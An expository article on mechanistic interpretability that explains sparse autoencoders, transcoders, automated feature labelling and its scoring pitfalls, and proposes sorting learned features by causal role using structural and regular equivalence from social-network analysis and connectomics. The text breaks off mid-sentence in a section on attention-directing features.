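# Typing learned features by their causal role rather than by what activates them

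## What a learned feature is and how it usually gets its name

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by the computations inside it. The field exists because people don't write those computations themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training produces billions of numbers, and reading them one at a time doesn't explain what the network does.

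Researchers therefore look for larger units. A common choice is the learned feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity that a second network picks out. Each feature is active on only some inputs, and when active it pushes the model's later computation in one fixed direction. A single model can yield millions of features, so they need names, and a feature's name usually comes from the text that activates it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. One could also sort features by causal role, meaning what drives them and what they drive. The two ways of sorting can group the same features differently.

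### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers (a vector), passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and ends with a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as attention, which moves information from one token's position to another's, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

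Both parts communicate through the residual stream. At each position, the stream is a running sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. A layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries and writes to it by adding another vector. What an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Since reading and writing are both linear, multiplying one layer's output weights by another's input weights gives the strength of the connection between them, even when many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. With them, one can study what a component feeds into without running the model on any text.

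Most MLP neurons are polysemantic, which makes them poor units to study even though they are the obvious choice. A neuron is a single number that the MLP computes between its input and its output, and a polysemantic one fires on a range of unrelated things that no short description covers. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. The residual stream is crowded too. By Elhage and colleagues' count, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension could already have written to it.

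### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the vector of activations $x$ at one place in the model, translates it into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original from that list. In the notation of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, lightly adapted, the two steps are

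$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature, and multiplying it by $x$ measures how strongly that feature's pattern is present. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a feature is either off or on with a positive strength. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the fixed direction that one feature writes. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant.

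The standard training loss, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives it, is $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity in $z$, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. The list $z$ is often at least 32 times as long as $x$, but few of its entries are active at once. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features were active at a time, in dictionaries of up to 262,000. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. A feature is whatever direction helps to reconstruct activations while keeping total activity low, and someone has to work out afterwards what it stands for.

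A transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Its features therefore stand in for a piece of the model's computation, while an SAE's features describe the model's state at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the resulting model agreed with the original about the most likely next token in half of the test cases. That is impressive for a replacement built from interpretable features, but those features only approximate the original model, which may compute the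 same thing by other means.

Researchers outside the large companies can use both tools. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's open collection Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how well one unit's examples can be told from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when only the strongest activations were used, but fell behind when weaker activations were included. In 13 open transcoders, many features were near copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. These copies made up a small share of most dictionaries but close to half of the active features in late layers. The other features varied more from one training run to the next, so a list of features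 depends on both the model and the dictionary.

### How a label comes about

Automated labelling took shape in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. An explainer received passages on which a neuron was active, along with the activations, and wrote a short description. A simulator received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or better.

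Paulo and colleagues turned this into a pipeline for SAE features. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded when each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked which tokens activated it and how strongly, and asked another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, what the snippets had in common. One feature was active in snippets such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and Llama labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with the sense of a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

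The label depends on which snippets are chosen. Labels based on the strongest activations describe those cases precisely but miss many of the weaker ones, while labels based on the whole range cover more but can be too broad to describe much. Recent work often mixes the two kinds of snippets. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and has two language models write labels and test each other's.

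Scoring has changed as well, mainly because simulation is expensive. Paulo and colleagues proposed treating a label as a yes-or-no test. In detection, a language model reads the label and a snippet and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the snippet. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place. With Llama 70B as the judge, fuzzing costs $676 per 100,000 features, against $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. Fuzzing scores also agreed somewhat better with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.60).

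These scores deserve less trust than they usually get. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, and found that the way the software builds the test reveals the answers. In snippets where the feature is active, the software marks only the tokens with at least 0.3 of the peak activation. In inactive snippets, it marks a fixed number of tokens, which it computes from a more inclusive count. The inactive snippets therefore had 3.6 marks on average, and the active ones had 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marks used in inactive snippets, and that counted marks without using the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that read the label reached 0.838.

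The labels still carry some information. On text without these cues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right label, and at 0.013 when it had another feature's label. Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong, but a high score on such a test is poor evidence by itself that a label is good.

Labellers have also begun to use more than the activating text. The main addition is the logit lens, a quick way to estimate which output tokens a feature favours. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, the model's last step, which turns the residual stream into logits. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also gives its explainer the top tokens from this calculation. The estimate covers only the feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers, so it is probably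 most informative near the end of the model.

Neuronpedia's new labelling method, *np_max-act-logits*, shows the labeller 24 tokens around a feature's strongest activation and the ten tokens the feature promotes most. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives two cases where this extra material helped. The older method had described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The tokens it promoted were all cities, so the new label is "cities". Another feature had been labelled "citation numbers", but the token right after its strongest activation was always an 8, and the label is now "say 8".

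In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent revises its own feature labels. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, tests them on the model, and adjusts the label where it failed. By the paper's metrics, the revised label beat the one-shot label for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on which model did the revising. One feature with a label about technical troubleshooting turned out to activate only on informal French. Labels are also criticised for vague wording. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a structured language for labels that is as accurate as ordinary prose and more consistent.

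In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do without a list of features. They train one copy of a model to describe a whole activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes contain invented details. For single features, the standard description is still the snippets with the strongest activation plus the tokens from the logit lens, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

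### Ways to test what a feature does

Learning a feature's effects requires intervening on it or tracing its connections. Ablation means setting the feature to zero and comparing the model's output with the original. Steering means raising or lowering the feature, or adding a chosen direction to the residual stream, and watching what the model does. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector at the line break of a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 had been about to end with "rabbit", and about half the time the model produced a rhyme on "mouse" or "house" instead. Such interventions test causal relevance on a specified set of inputs, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so a feature that does nothing on one prompt may still be essential on another.

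An attribution graph is a map of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from transcoder features. They hold fixed the pattern of which positions attend to which, so that what remains between features is linear, and define the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

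where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ the virtual weight between the two. The edges running into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. An edge measures direct influence only, whereas ablating a feature shows its effect through all routes at once.

One of their prompts introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and breaks off after the first letter of its acronym. The model completes it with "DAG". In the graph, features for each of the three remaining words lead to features that promote that word's first letter in the correct place, and these lead to a group of "say DAG" features and then to the output. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group similar features into boxes. Hanna and colleagues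 call such a box a supernode and describe it as a set of nodes that seem to perform similar functions. This grouping already amounts to sorting features by role, by eye. A known limitation of the graphs is that they hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved between positions but not why.

### When a feature is active and what it changes

An activation label describes when a feature is active. The feature's role consists of what it depends on and what it changes. An invented example shows why inferring the role from the label can fail.

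Suppose a model has two features, A and B, that are both active on the names of months and almost nowhere else. Any labeller would call both of them "month names", and any scorer would rate both labels highly. Feature A drives later features that promote numbers, so that "They signed the treaty on March" continues with a day. Feature B drives later features that track the season, which matter when the text mentions snow or harvests. Without A, the model loses the day of the month, whereas without B it still gets the date right but may describe snow in July. A third feature, C, is active on the word "chapter" and drives the same number-promoting features as A, so its effect is much the same as A's even though their labels have nothing in common.

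The encoder determines when a feature is active, while the feature's effect depends on the decoder and on whatever later layers read from the direction it writes. Training an SAE links activation and effect to some extent, because the direction a feature writes has to help rebuild the vector it read. A transcoder feature reads one vector and helps predict another, so the link is weaker.

OpenAI acknowledged the gap when it announced the 2023 method, noting that a neuron active on full stops might be signalling that a capital letter comes next, or it might be counting sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* also treats both causes and effects as part of a feature's role.

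How often real features behave like A, B and C is an empirical question, and so is whether sorting features by their causes and effects would reveal mechanisms that the labels miss. Counting such cases first requires a definition of when two features have the same role. A strict definition from the study of social networks is structural equivalence, where two nodes are equivalent if they have the same links to the same other nodes.

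## What it means for two features to have the same role in a network

Structural equivalence comes from sociology, where researchers could sort people by attributes such as age or income, or by how they relate to one another. *Introduction to social network methods* (Hanneman and Riddle, 2005) defines social roles by relations. In its example, borrowed from Marx, a person can be a worker only in relation to a capitalist. An activation label is like an attribute because one can write it without knowing about any other feature, whereas a description of a feature's role has to mention other features. Formal definitions of "same role" differ in how much the surroundings of two nodes must have in common.

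### Three definitions of equivalence

A network consists of nodes and directed links between them, and it may have several types of link. Write $a\,R\,x$ if node $a$ has a link of type $R$ to node $x$. Lorrain and White (1971), in *Structural Equivalence of Individuals in Social Networks*, call $a$ and $b$ structurally equivalent if, for every type $R$ and every node $x$,

$$a\,R\,x \iff b\,R\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad x\,R\,a \iff x\,R\,b$$

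Two structurally equivalent nodes have exactly the same links to the same other nodes, so swapping them would leave the network unchanged. Lorrain and White also count a chain of links, such as the tie to one's boss's friend, as a type of relation, so they compare indirect connections as well as direct ones.

Structural equivalence is a very strict standard. *The Class of All Regular Equivalences* (Borgatti and Everett, 1989) discusses a six-node network that can be read as an organisation chart. Director $a$ is above two managers, $b$ and $c$. Workers $d$ and $e$ report to $b$, and worker $f$ reports to $c$. Only $d$ and $e$ are structurally equivalent. Worker $f$ may do the same job, but isn't equivalent to them because $f$ has a different manager. By the same logic, two doctors with different patients don't have the same role, which fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "role".

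Automorphic equivalence drops the requirement that the neighbours be the same individuals. An automorphism is a relabelling $\varphi$ of the nodes that preserves the pattern of links, so that $u\,R\,v$ holds exactly when $\varphi(u)\,R\,\varphi(v)$ does. As Lerner (2005) explains in *Role Assignments*, two nodes are automorphically equivalent if some automorphism maps one to the other. In the chart, managers $b$ and $c$ are not equivalent because $b$ has two workers and $c$ has one. If $c$ hires a second worker, $g$, swapping the two managers along with their teams leaves the pattern of links unchanged. The managers are then equivalent, and so are all four workers.

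Automorphic equivalence still depends on how many connections a node has. A doctor with two nurses and five patients is not automorphically equivalent to one with three nurses and eleven patients, even though both are plainly doctors. Borgatti and Everett point out that the two couldn't simply trade places, since they need different amounts of office space.

Regular equivalence captures that. White and Reitz (1983), in *Graph and semigroup homomorphisms on networks of relations*, define it for a whole grouping of the nodes. Write $a \equiv b$ if the grouping puts $a$ and $b$ together. The grouping is regular if, whenever $a \equiv b$,

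$$a\,R\,c \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a } d \text{ with } b\,R\,d \text{ and } d \equiv c$$

$$c\,R\,a \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a } d \text{ with } d\,R\,b \text{ and } d \equiv c$$

If one member of a group links to a node of some kind, every other member must link to at least one node of that kind, and the same goes for incoming links. In the original chart, with $f$ alone under $c$, the grouping into director, managers and workers is regular.

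The definition is circular because it refers to kinds of node, and those kinds are the groups one is trying to find. One has to propose a complete grouping and check it, rather than test a pair of nodes in isolation. Several groupings of the same network may pass. A grouping passes whenever the nodes within each group are structurally equivalent, and the grouping of all nodes by automorphic equivalence also passes.

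According to Lerner, the two stricter definitions have limited use in practice. Structurally equivalent nodes share their neighbours, so they are never more than two steps apart unless they have no links at all. Irregular networks also have hardly any automorphisms. The problem is worse for features, because the weights between them are real numbers and two features will practically never have exactly the same ones.

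### When regular equivalence says too little

Regular equivalence has the opposite weakness, because it can accept uninformative groupings. Putting every node in its own group always satisfies the definition, and putting all the nodes in one group sometimes does too. White and Reitz proved that every network has a coarsest regular grouping, of which all the others are refinements. Borgatti and Everett show that, leaving aside nodes with no links, this coarsest grouping is a single group exactly when the network has no sources (nodes without incoming links) and no sinks (nodes without outgoing links).

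If every node has at least one link in and one link out, and all nodes are treated as one kind, then every node has links to and from every kind. In an undirected network each link runs both ways, so the coarsest regular grouping is always trivial. For example, if the links in the organisation chart have no direction, the director ends up in the same group as the workers.

Giving each link a direction, from boss to subordinate, solves the problem with the chart. Borgatti and Everett describe a standard procedure that first separates sources, sinks and everything else. It then splits any group whose members have different kinds of neighbours, and repeats this until no group changes. In the chart, the first step already separates the director, the managers and the workers, and no further split is needed.

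A network of features is like the directed chart, because links run only from earlier layers to later ones. The earliest features are sources and the last ones are sinks, so the coarsest regular grouping can't put every feature in one group, but it can be almost as uninformative. In a network without loops, regularly equivalent nodes must have equally long chains leading into them. If $a$ and $b$ are regularly equivalent and a chain of five links ends at $a$, applying the definition link by link gives a chain of five links that ends at $b$. If every feature has a link to every feature in every later layer, which is roughly the case when any non-zero weight counts as a link, the coarsest regular grouping is the list of layers, and a feature's "role" is its layer number.

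Removing the weak links breaks this pattern up, but the groups then depend on the cutoff. One stray link can also lengthen a chain and separate two features that otherwise match.

The informative groupings lie somewhere between the extremes, but the theory doesn't specify which one to use. Lerner concludes that even irregular networks can have many regular groupings, and that it is unclear how to define the best one, let alone compute it. Even when the number of groups is fixed in advance, deciding whether an undirected network has a regular grouping with exactly $k$ groups is NP-complete for every $k$ of two or more, so no known algorithm is fast on all networks.

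### Blockmodels, profiles and communities

Sociologists mostly work with approximations. One of them is the blockmodel, a smaller network in which each group becomes a single node. To decide whether group $P$ has a link to group $Q$, one computes the density of links between their members:

$$r_{PQ} = \frac{\text{number of links from } P \text{ to } Q}{|P|\,|Q|}$$

If the members of each group are exactly structurally equivalent, the density between two groups is always 0 or 1. In real data, it falls in between. White and Reitz describe a common remedy that uses two cutoffs. A density up to the lower cutoff counts as no link, a density above the upper one counts as a link, and a grouping fails if any density falls between the cutoffs. For example, if 11 of the 12 possible links between three month-name features and four number features exist, the density is 0.92, which passes an upper cutoff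 of 0.9 but not one of 0.95.

White and Reitz note that no choice of cutoffs turns this into regular equivalence. Density doesn't measure how the links are spread among the nodes. Suppose two groups of four nodes have four links between them, a density of 0.25. If each node has exactly one partner in the other group, the pattern is regular. If all four links start from the same node, it isn't, because the other three nodes in that group have no link to the other group.

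The other common approximation compares nodes pair by pair. One writes down each node's links as a list of numbers, its role profile, and measures how similar two profiles are. A standard measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

which is 1 if the two profiles have the same proportions and 0 if the nodes have no partners in common. A clustering algorithm can then join the most similar nodes into groups. This is a graded version of structural equivalence, since each entry of the profile refers to one particular neighbour. It copes with weights of any size, and two nodes can match closely without matching perfectly.

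Members of a role group have similar links to the rest of the network but may have no links to each other, unlike members of a community, which have many links among themselves. Features in the same transcoder layer are an extreme case, because all of them read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so they can't feed each other. A search for roles would group a month-name feature with other features that drive the same number features, while a search for communities might group it with the number features themselves.

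*Accelerating with FlyBrainLab the discovery of the functional logic of the Drosophila brain* describes a search for densely connected groups of neurons in the fruit fly brain. The search produced eight groups, six of which corresponded to known brain regions. But a region contains many kinds of neuron, much as a hospital ward contains doctors, nurses and patients. Grouping by role would put neurons that do the same job in different regions together, as if grouping doctors from different wards.

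### What counts as a link between features

Researchers were already grouping artificial units by their connections before sparse autoencoders became common. In 2018, Watanabe and colleagues published a method that clustered the units of trained layered networks by the similarity of their connections to produce a simplified picture of each network. Those units were ordinary neurons, whose connections are part of the network. To group learned features the same way, researchers first have to define what counts as a connection between them.

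One option is a fixed weight, the virtual weight from the attribution graphs. If $d_s$ is the decoder column of feature $s$ and $e_t$ the encoder row of a later feature $t$, the weight from $s$ to $t$ is

$$w_{s \to t} = e_t \cdot d_s$$

A positive weight means that $s$ promotes $t$, and a negative weight means that $s$ suppresses it. In a cross-layer transcoder, $s$ has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to, so one first sums the directions for all layers before the one where $t$ reads.

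Fixed weights between features can be calculated without input text, and they cover every pair in the dictionary. Their main weakness is that some pairs have a sizeable weight but are never active together, so the link between them has no effect. Some researchers therefore correct the weights by how often two features are active on the same text. The simple product also leaves out attention, because it describes only what passes along the residual stream at one token's position. Linking features at different positions requires putting an attention head's weights into the middle of the product, and whether that link matters depends on where the head attends.

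The alternative is to use the contribution on a particular prompt, which is the same weight multiplied by the source's activation. This is the edge in an attribution graph. Contributions cover only the features that were active on that prompt, so a general role profile has to combine many prompts. Two features that are never active on the same prompt can still have similar roles, so the comparison can't rely on prompts they share.

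The choice of nodes matters as much as the choice of links. Lorrain and White describe a five-person hierarchy in which one type of link and its reverse combine into 21 distinct relations. If one well-placed person leaves, only five of those relations remain. They warn against cutting an arbitrary piece out of a social system and analysing it alone. Researchers who study features have to do something similar, because every dictionary leaves out part of what the model represents and pruning removes most of the nodes in an attribution graph.

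Features can promote or suppress one another, which further complicates defining their roles. These can be treated as two types of relation, and White and Reitz extend their definitions to networks with several types. They also consider a stricter rule, under which any two roles may be connected by only one combination of relations. Under this rule, a network can have several equally simple groupings, none of which reduces to another. They conclude that roles can cut across one another, so it may be impossible to give each person a single role. There is no obvious reason to expect this to be easier for features.

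### Two features with one label, and two with no shared neighbours

This invented example shows how profiles and labels can conflict. Three features receive input from two earlier features, X and Y, and can drive two later ones. One of the later features makes the model state a falsehood, and the other makes it discuss dishonesty.

| Feature | Activation label | Input from X | Input from Y | Output to "state a falsehood" | Output to "discuss dishonesty" |
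|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lying | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| B | lying | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| C | secrets | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Sorting by label puts A with B. Their outputs don't overlap, so only the inputs contribute to the sum of products of their profiles, which is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Dividing by the lengths of the two profiles, 1.21 and 1.14, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.59. For A and C it is about 0.99. Sorting by role therefore puts A with C, which is the grouping one would want when looking for the features that make a model lie.

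The similarity score of 0.59 combines a perfect match between A and B on inputs with no match at all on outputs, so it makes sense to compare the two halves of the profile separately. A and B have the same label because their inputs match, but they shouldn't count as the same mechanism when their outputs are so different.

Another feature, D, has the same profile as A, except that its weight to "state a falsehood" is −0.8. It is active when A is, but it makes the model less likely to lie. Its cosine similarity to A is only 0.12. A method that discards signs, or records only whether a link exists, would treat A and D as identical, which is a serious mistake here because they have opposite effects on lying.

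A feature's scale can also make its role profile misleading. Multiplying A's encoder weights and bias by ten and dividing its decoder direction by ten leaves the dictionary's output unchanged, because the larger activation cancels the smaller direction. But A's profile becomes (9, 1, 0.08, 0), its similarity to B rises to 0.79, and its similarity to C falls to 0.67, which changes its nearest neighbour. Giving every decoder direction the same length removes this ambiguity, and role profiles aren't very useful without that step.

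Profile similarity can miss a shared role, as a second example shows. Suppose one feature helps the model copy the word "apple" by taking input from an "apple appeared earlier" feature and driving a "say apple" feature. Another does the same for "car". The two copying features have no neighbours in common, so their cosine similarity is zero and structural equivalence separates them. Regular equivalence puts them in one group, the two "appeared earlier" features in a second, and the two "say" features in a third. Most people would call this the right answer, since both copying features do the same job on different words.

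But regular equivalence would also admit a feature that receives "France appeared earlier" and drives "say Paris". This feature looks up a capital and copies nothing, but it sits in the same kind of chain, with one feature before it and one after. The wiring alone doesn't capture the difference, though one could add another type of link that connects an "appeared earlier" feature to a "say" feature when both concern the same word. White and Reitz's definitions allow for such additions, and Borgatti and Everett modified the standard algorithm so that it respects any attributes a researcher supplies. The extra information would have to come from the text that activates the neighbours or from the tokens they promote, so sorting by role in this looser sense still requires labels for a feature's neighbours, though not for the feature itself.

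Another method, between comparing individual neighbours and comparing only their kinds, is to group the neighbours and add up each feature's weights to each group. The profiles of the two copying features would then match, since each would have an entry for "some word appeared earlier" and one for "say some word". Lerner describes a strict version for undirected networks, in which nodes with the same role must have the same number of neighbours in every other role. The method needs an initial grouping, which one can then revise.

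### Sorting neurons by their wiring

Researchers have no agreed list of the true types of feature in a language model, so it is hard to tell whether any of these methods finds the right groups. Neuroscientists can check their groups more easily, because they have wiring diagrams of real nervous systems and have spent decades sorting the same neurons by shape and position.

Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, inferred types for 950 neurons from a mouse retina. Their statistical model assumes that each neuron has a hidden type and that the chance of a link between two neurons depends on their types and the distance between them. The method also estimates the number of types, and it can use how deep each cell body lies and where the neuron's synapses are. The types it found broadly matched the main classes of retinal neuron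 but were fewer than the 71 that anatomists had distinguished.

When given only the wiring, without distances, the model found small patches of neighbouring cells. Retinal neurons connect mostly to cells nearby, so two neurons of the same type on opposite sides of the retina have no partners in common. This is the same problem as with "apple" and "car". The model's groupings matched the anatomists' more closely as it received more of the information they had used, and most closely with wiring, distance, depth and synapse positions together.

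Jonas and Kording also hid some of the links and had each method predict them. All the methods did fairly well, scoring around 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet one standard method produced groups very different from the anatomists'. Predicting links well is therefore weak evidence that a method's groups are real.

Their method was less convincing on the roundworm *C. elegans*. Applied to 279 of the animal's 302 neurons, it tended to merge several known types into one. The journal's reviewers objected that very few of the groups were made up purely of sensory neurons, motor neurons or interneurons, and Jonas and Kording responded by measuring this and toning down their claim. In their simulations, the method identified distinct types even when the underlying variation was continuous. It did better on part of the old 6502 microprocessor, where it picked out groups that a chip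 designer would recognise, such as the clocked transistors that store the circuit's state.

A much larger study, *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024), used the FlyWire project's map of a fruit fly's brain. It sorted about 38,500 neurons of the right optic lobe into 227 types, using the middle way described above. Each neuron's profile has 454 entries, which count the synapses it receives from each type and the synapses it sends to each type. Two neurons can therefore have similar profiles without sharing any individual partners, and cells from opposite ends of the visual field can be assigned the same type.

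Matsliah and colleagues compared profiles using the weighted Jaccard distance. To calculate it, take the smaller of the two values in each entry, add these up, divide by the sum of the larger values, and subtract the result from one. The invented features A and B are 0.6 apart by this measure, and A and C are about 0.1 apart. The measure suits synapse counts, which are never negative, but it would need changes to handle features that suppress each other.

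For 98 per cent of the neurons, the nearest type centre was that of their already assigned type. When the researchers checked a sample of the disagreements, the algorithm was usually right and the human annotator wrong. Short rules based on a neuron's connections also identified its type accurately. For example, the rule that a neuron is a T5b cell if it receives input from a Tm9 cell and sends output to an Am1 and an LPi15 cell has 99 per cent precision and 99 per cent recall. Across nearly all types, the best such rules had an average F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.93.

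Human analysts drew up the first list of types, mainly from the neurons' shapes, and the profiles depended on that list from the start. These numbers therefore don't show that wiring alone recovers the types. The 98 per cent measures whether the final groups are internally consistent, and it gives little evidence of what the method would have found from scratch. Matsliah and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

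The stronger evidence comes from cases where wiring corrected the older methods. Experts had struggled to sort Tm5 cells into three established types, and the wiring showed that there were six. Eight types of T4 and T5 cell look like a single type in the gene activity of adult flies, though each has its own pattern of connections. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports that accompanying studies used connectivity to identify mammalian cell types that are hard to tell apart by shape. All these cases resemble features A and B, which look alike until one examines what they connect to.

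Matsliah and colleagues also had a check that didn't depend on similarity of wiring. The cells of a genuine type should cover the visual field in an orderly way, so the researchers accepted a split only if the resulting types did this, and they confirmed mergers by checking whether coverage improved. Features have no visual field to cover, so the closest substitute is to intervene on the members of a proposed group and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way.

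## What a model's weights show about roles without any input text

Every weight in a language model is a stored number, so researchers can read the model's wiring directly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights to study SAE features in three open models: Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied each feature's weights by the model's weights, sorted the features by the results, and then removed a sample of the features to test whether the predictions held on real text.

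### Four products of a feature's weights

Liu and Deng multiply a feature's encoder row $e_i$ and decoder column $d_i$ by four of the model's own matrices.

| Product | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| $W_E\,e_i$ | Which input tokens activate the feature |
| $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$ | Which output tokens the feature promotes |
| $q_i^{(h)} = W_Q^{(h)}\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$ | How the feature changes the query in head $h$ of the next attention layer |
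| $k_i^{(h)} = W_K^{(h)}\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$ | How the feature changes the key in that head |

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, which holds each token's starting vector, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, so the second product is the logit lens. The function "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. The model normalizes the residual stream this way before each layer takes it as input.

The other two products concern attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. A head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. The more closely the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more information the head moves from the earlier position to the later one. A feature that changes the query therefore changes where its position gets information from, and a feature that changes the key changes how much information later positions get from it, but neither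 effect would appear in a list of tokens.

### Features tied to particular tokens

Liu and Deng treat a feature's token scores as picking out a coherent set only if they pass three tests. The ten highest-scoring tokens must be spelled alike, the model's vectors for those ten must point in similar directions, and the scores of the top 100 must be concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed, in Gemma-2-9B, promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust".

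None of the three measures has a natural cutoff. For the output tokens, Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for the layer two thirds of the way through the model and applied it to all the other layers. On average, 24 per cent of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end.

The averages mean little by themselves, because the cutoffs are set so that half the features in the chosen layer pass each test. Moving the cutoffs from the 25th percentile to the 75th lowers the average for Gemma-2-2B from 50 per cent to 10. The pattern across layers changes much less. Over the same range of cutoffs, each model's layer-by-layer profile for output tokens kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original.

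Unlike in Gemma, hardly any early features in Llama-3.1-8B promote a coherent set of output tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. Many early features instead respond to particular input tokens, and the share that do becomes negligible after the first third of the model. The two models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a direction that represents a token at the input also represents it at the output, while Llama uses separate matrices. An analysis that looked only at promoted tokens would therefore miss almost all of Llama's early features.

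As a check, Liu and Deng showed another language model the top five tokens of thousands of features and asked whether they shared one meaning. Its answers agreed well with the tests (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the sample left out doubtful cases, because it contained only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three. The spelling test is also stricter than the ordinary idea of meaning. Liu and Deng told the model to count a list of colours as coherent, yet "red" and "blue" share almost no letters. The "cities" feature that Lin relabelled on Neuronpedia would probably fail the spelling test for the same reason.

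*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for transcoders, called WeightLens. It collects the tokens that match a feature's encoder unusually well, and adds tokens from earlier features with unusually strong virtual weights to that feature. It then runs each candidate through the model and keeps those that activate the feature. This produced a description for 59 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 33 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B, with the fewest in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Where WeightLens failed, activation labels tended to score poorly too, so token descriptions from weights may not fill the gaps that those labels leave.

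### Features that direct attention

Features without coherent tokens may still matter to the next attention layer. For every pair of features, Liu and Deng calculated how strongly a position where feature $i$ is active would attend to one where feature $j$ is active:

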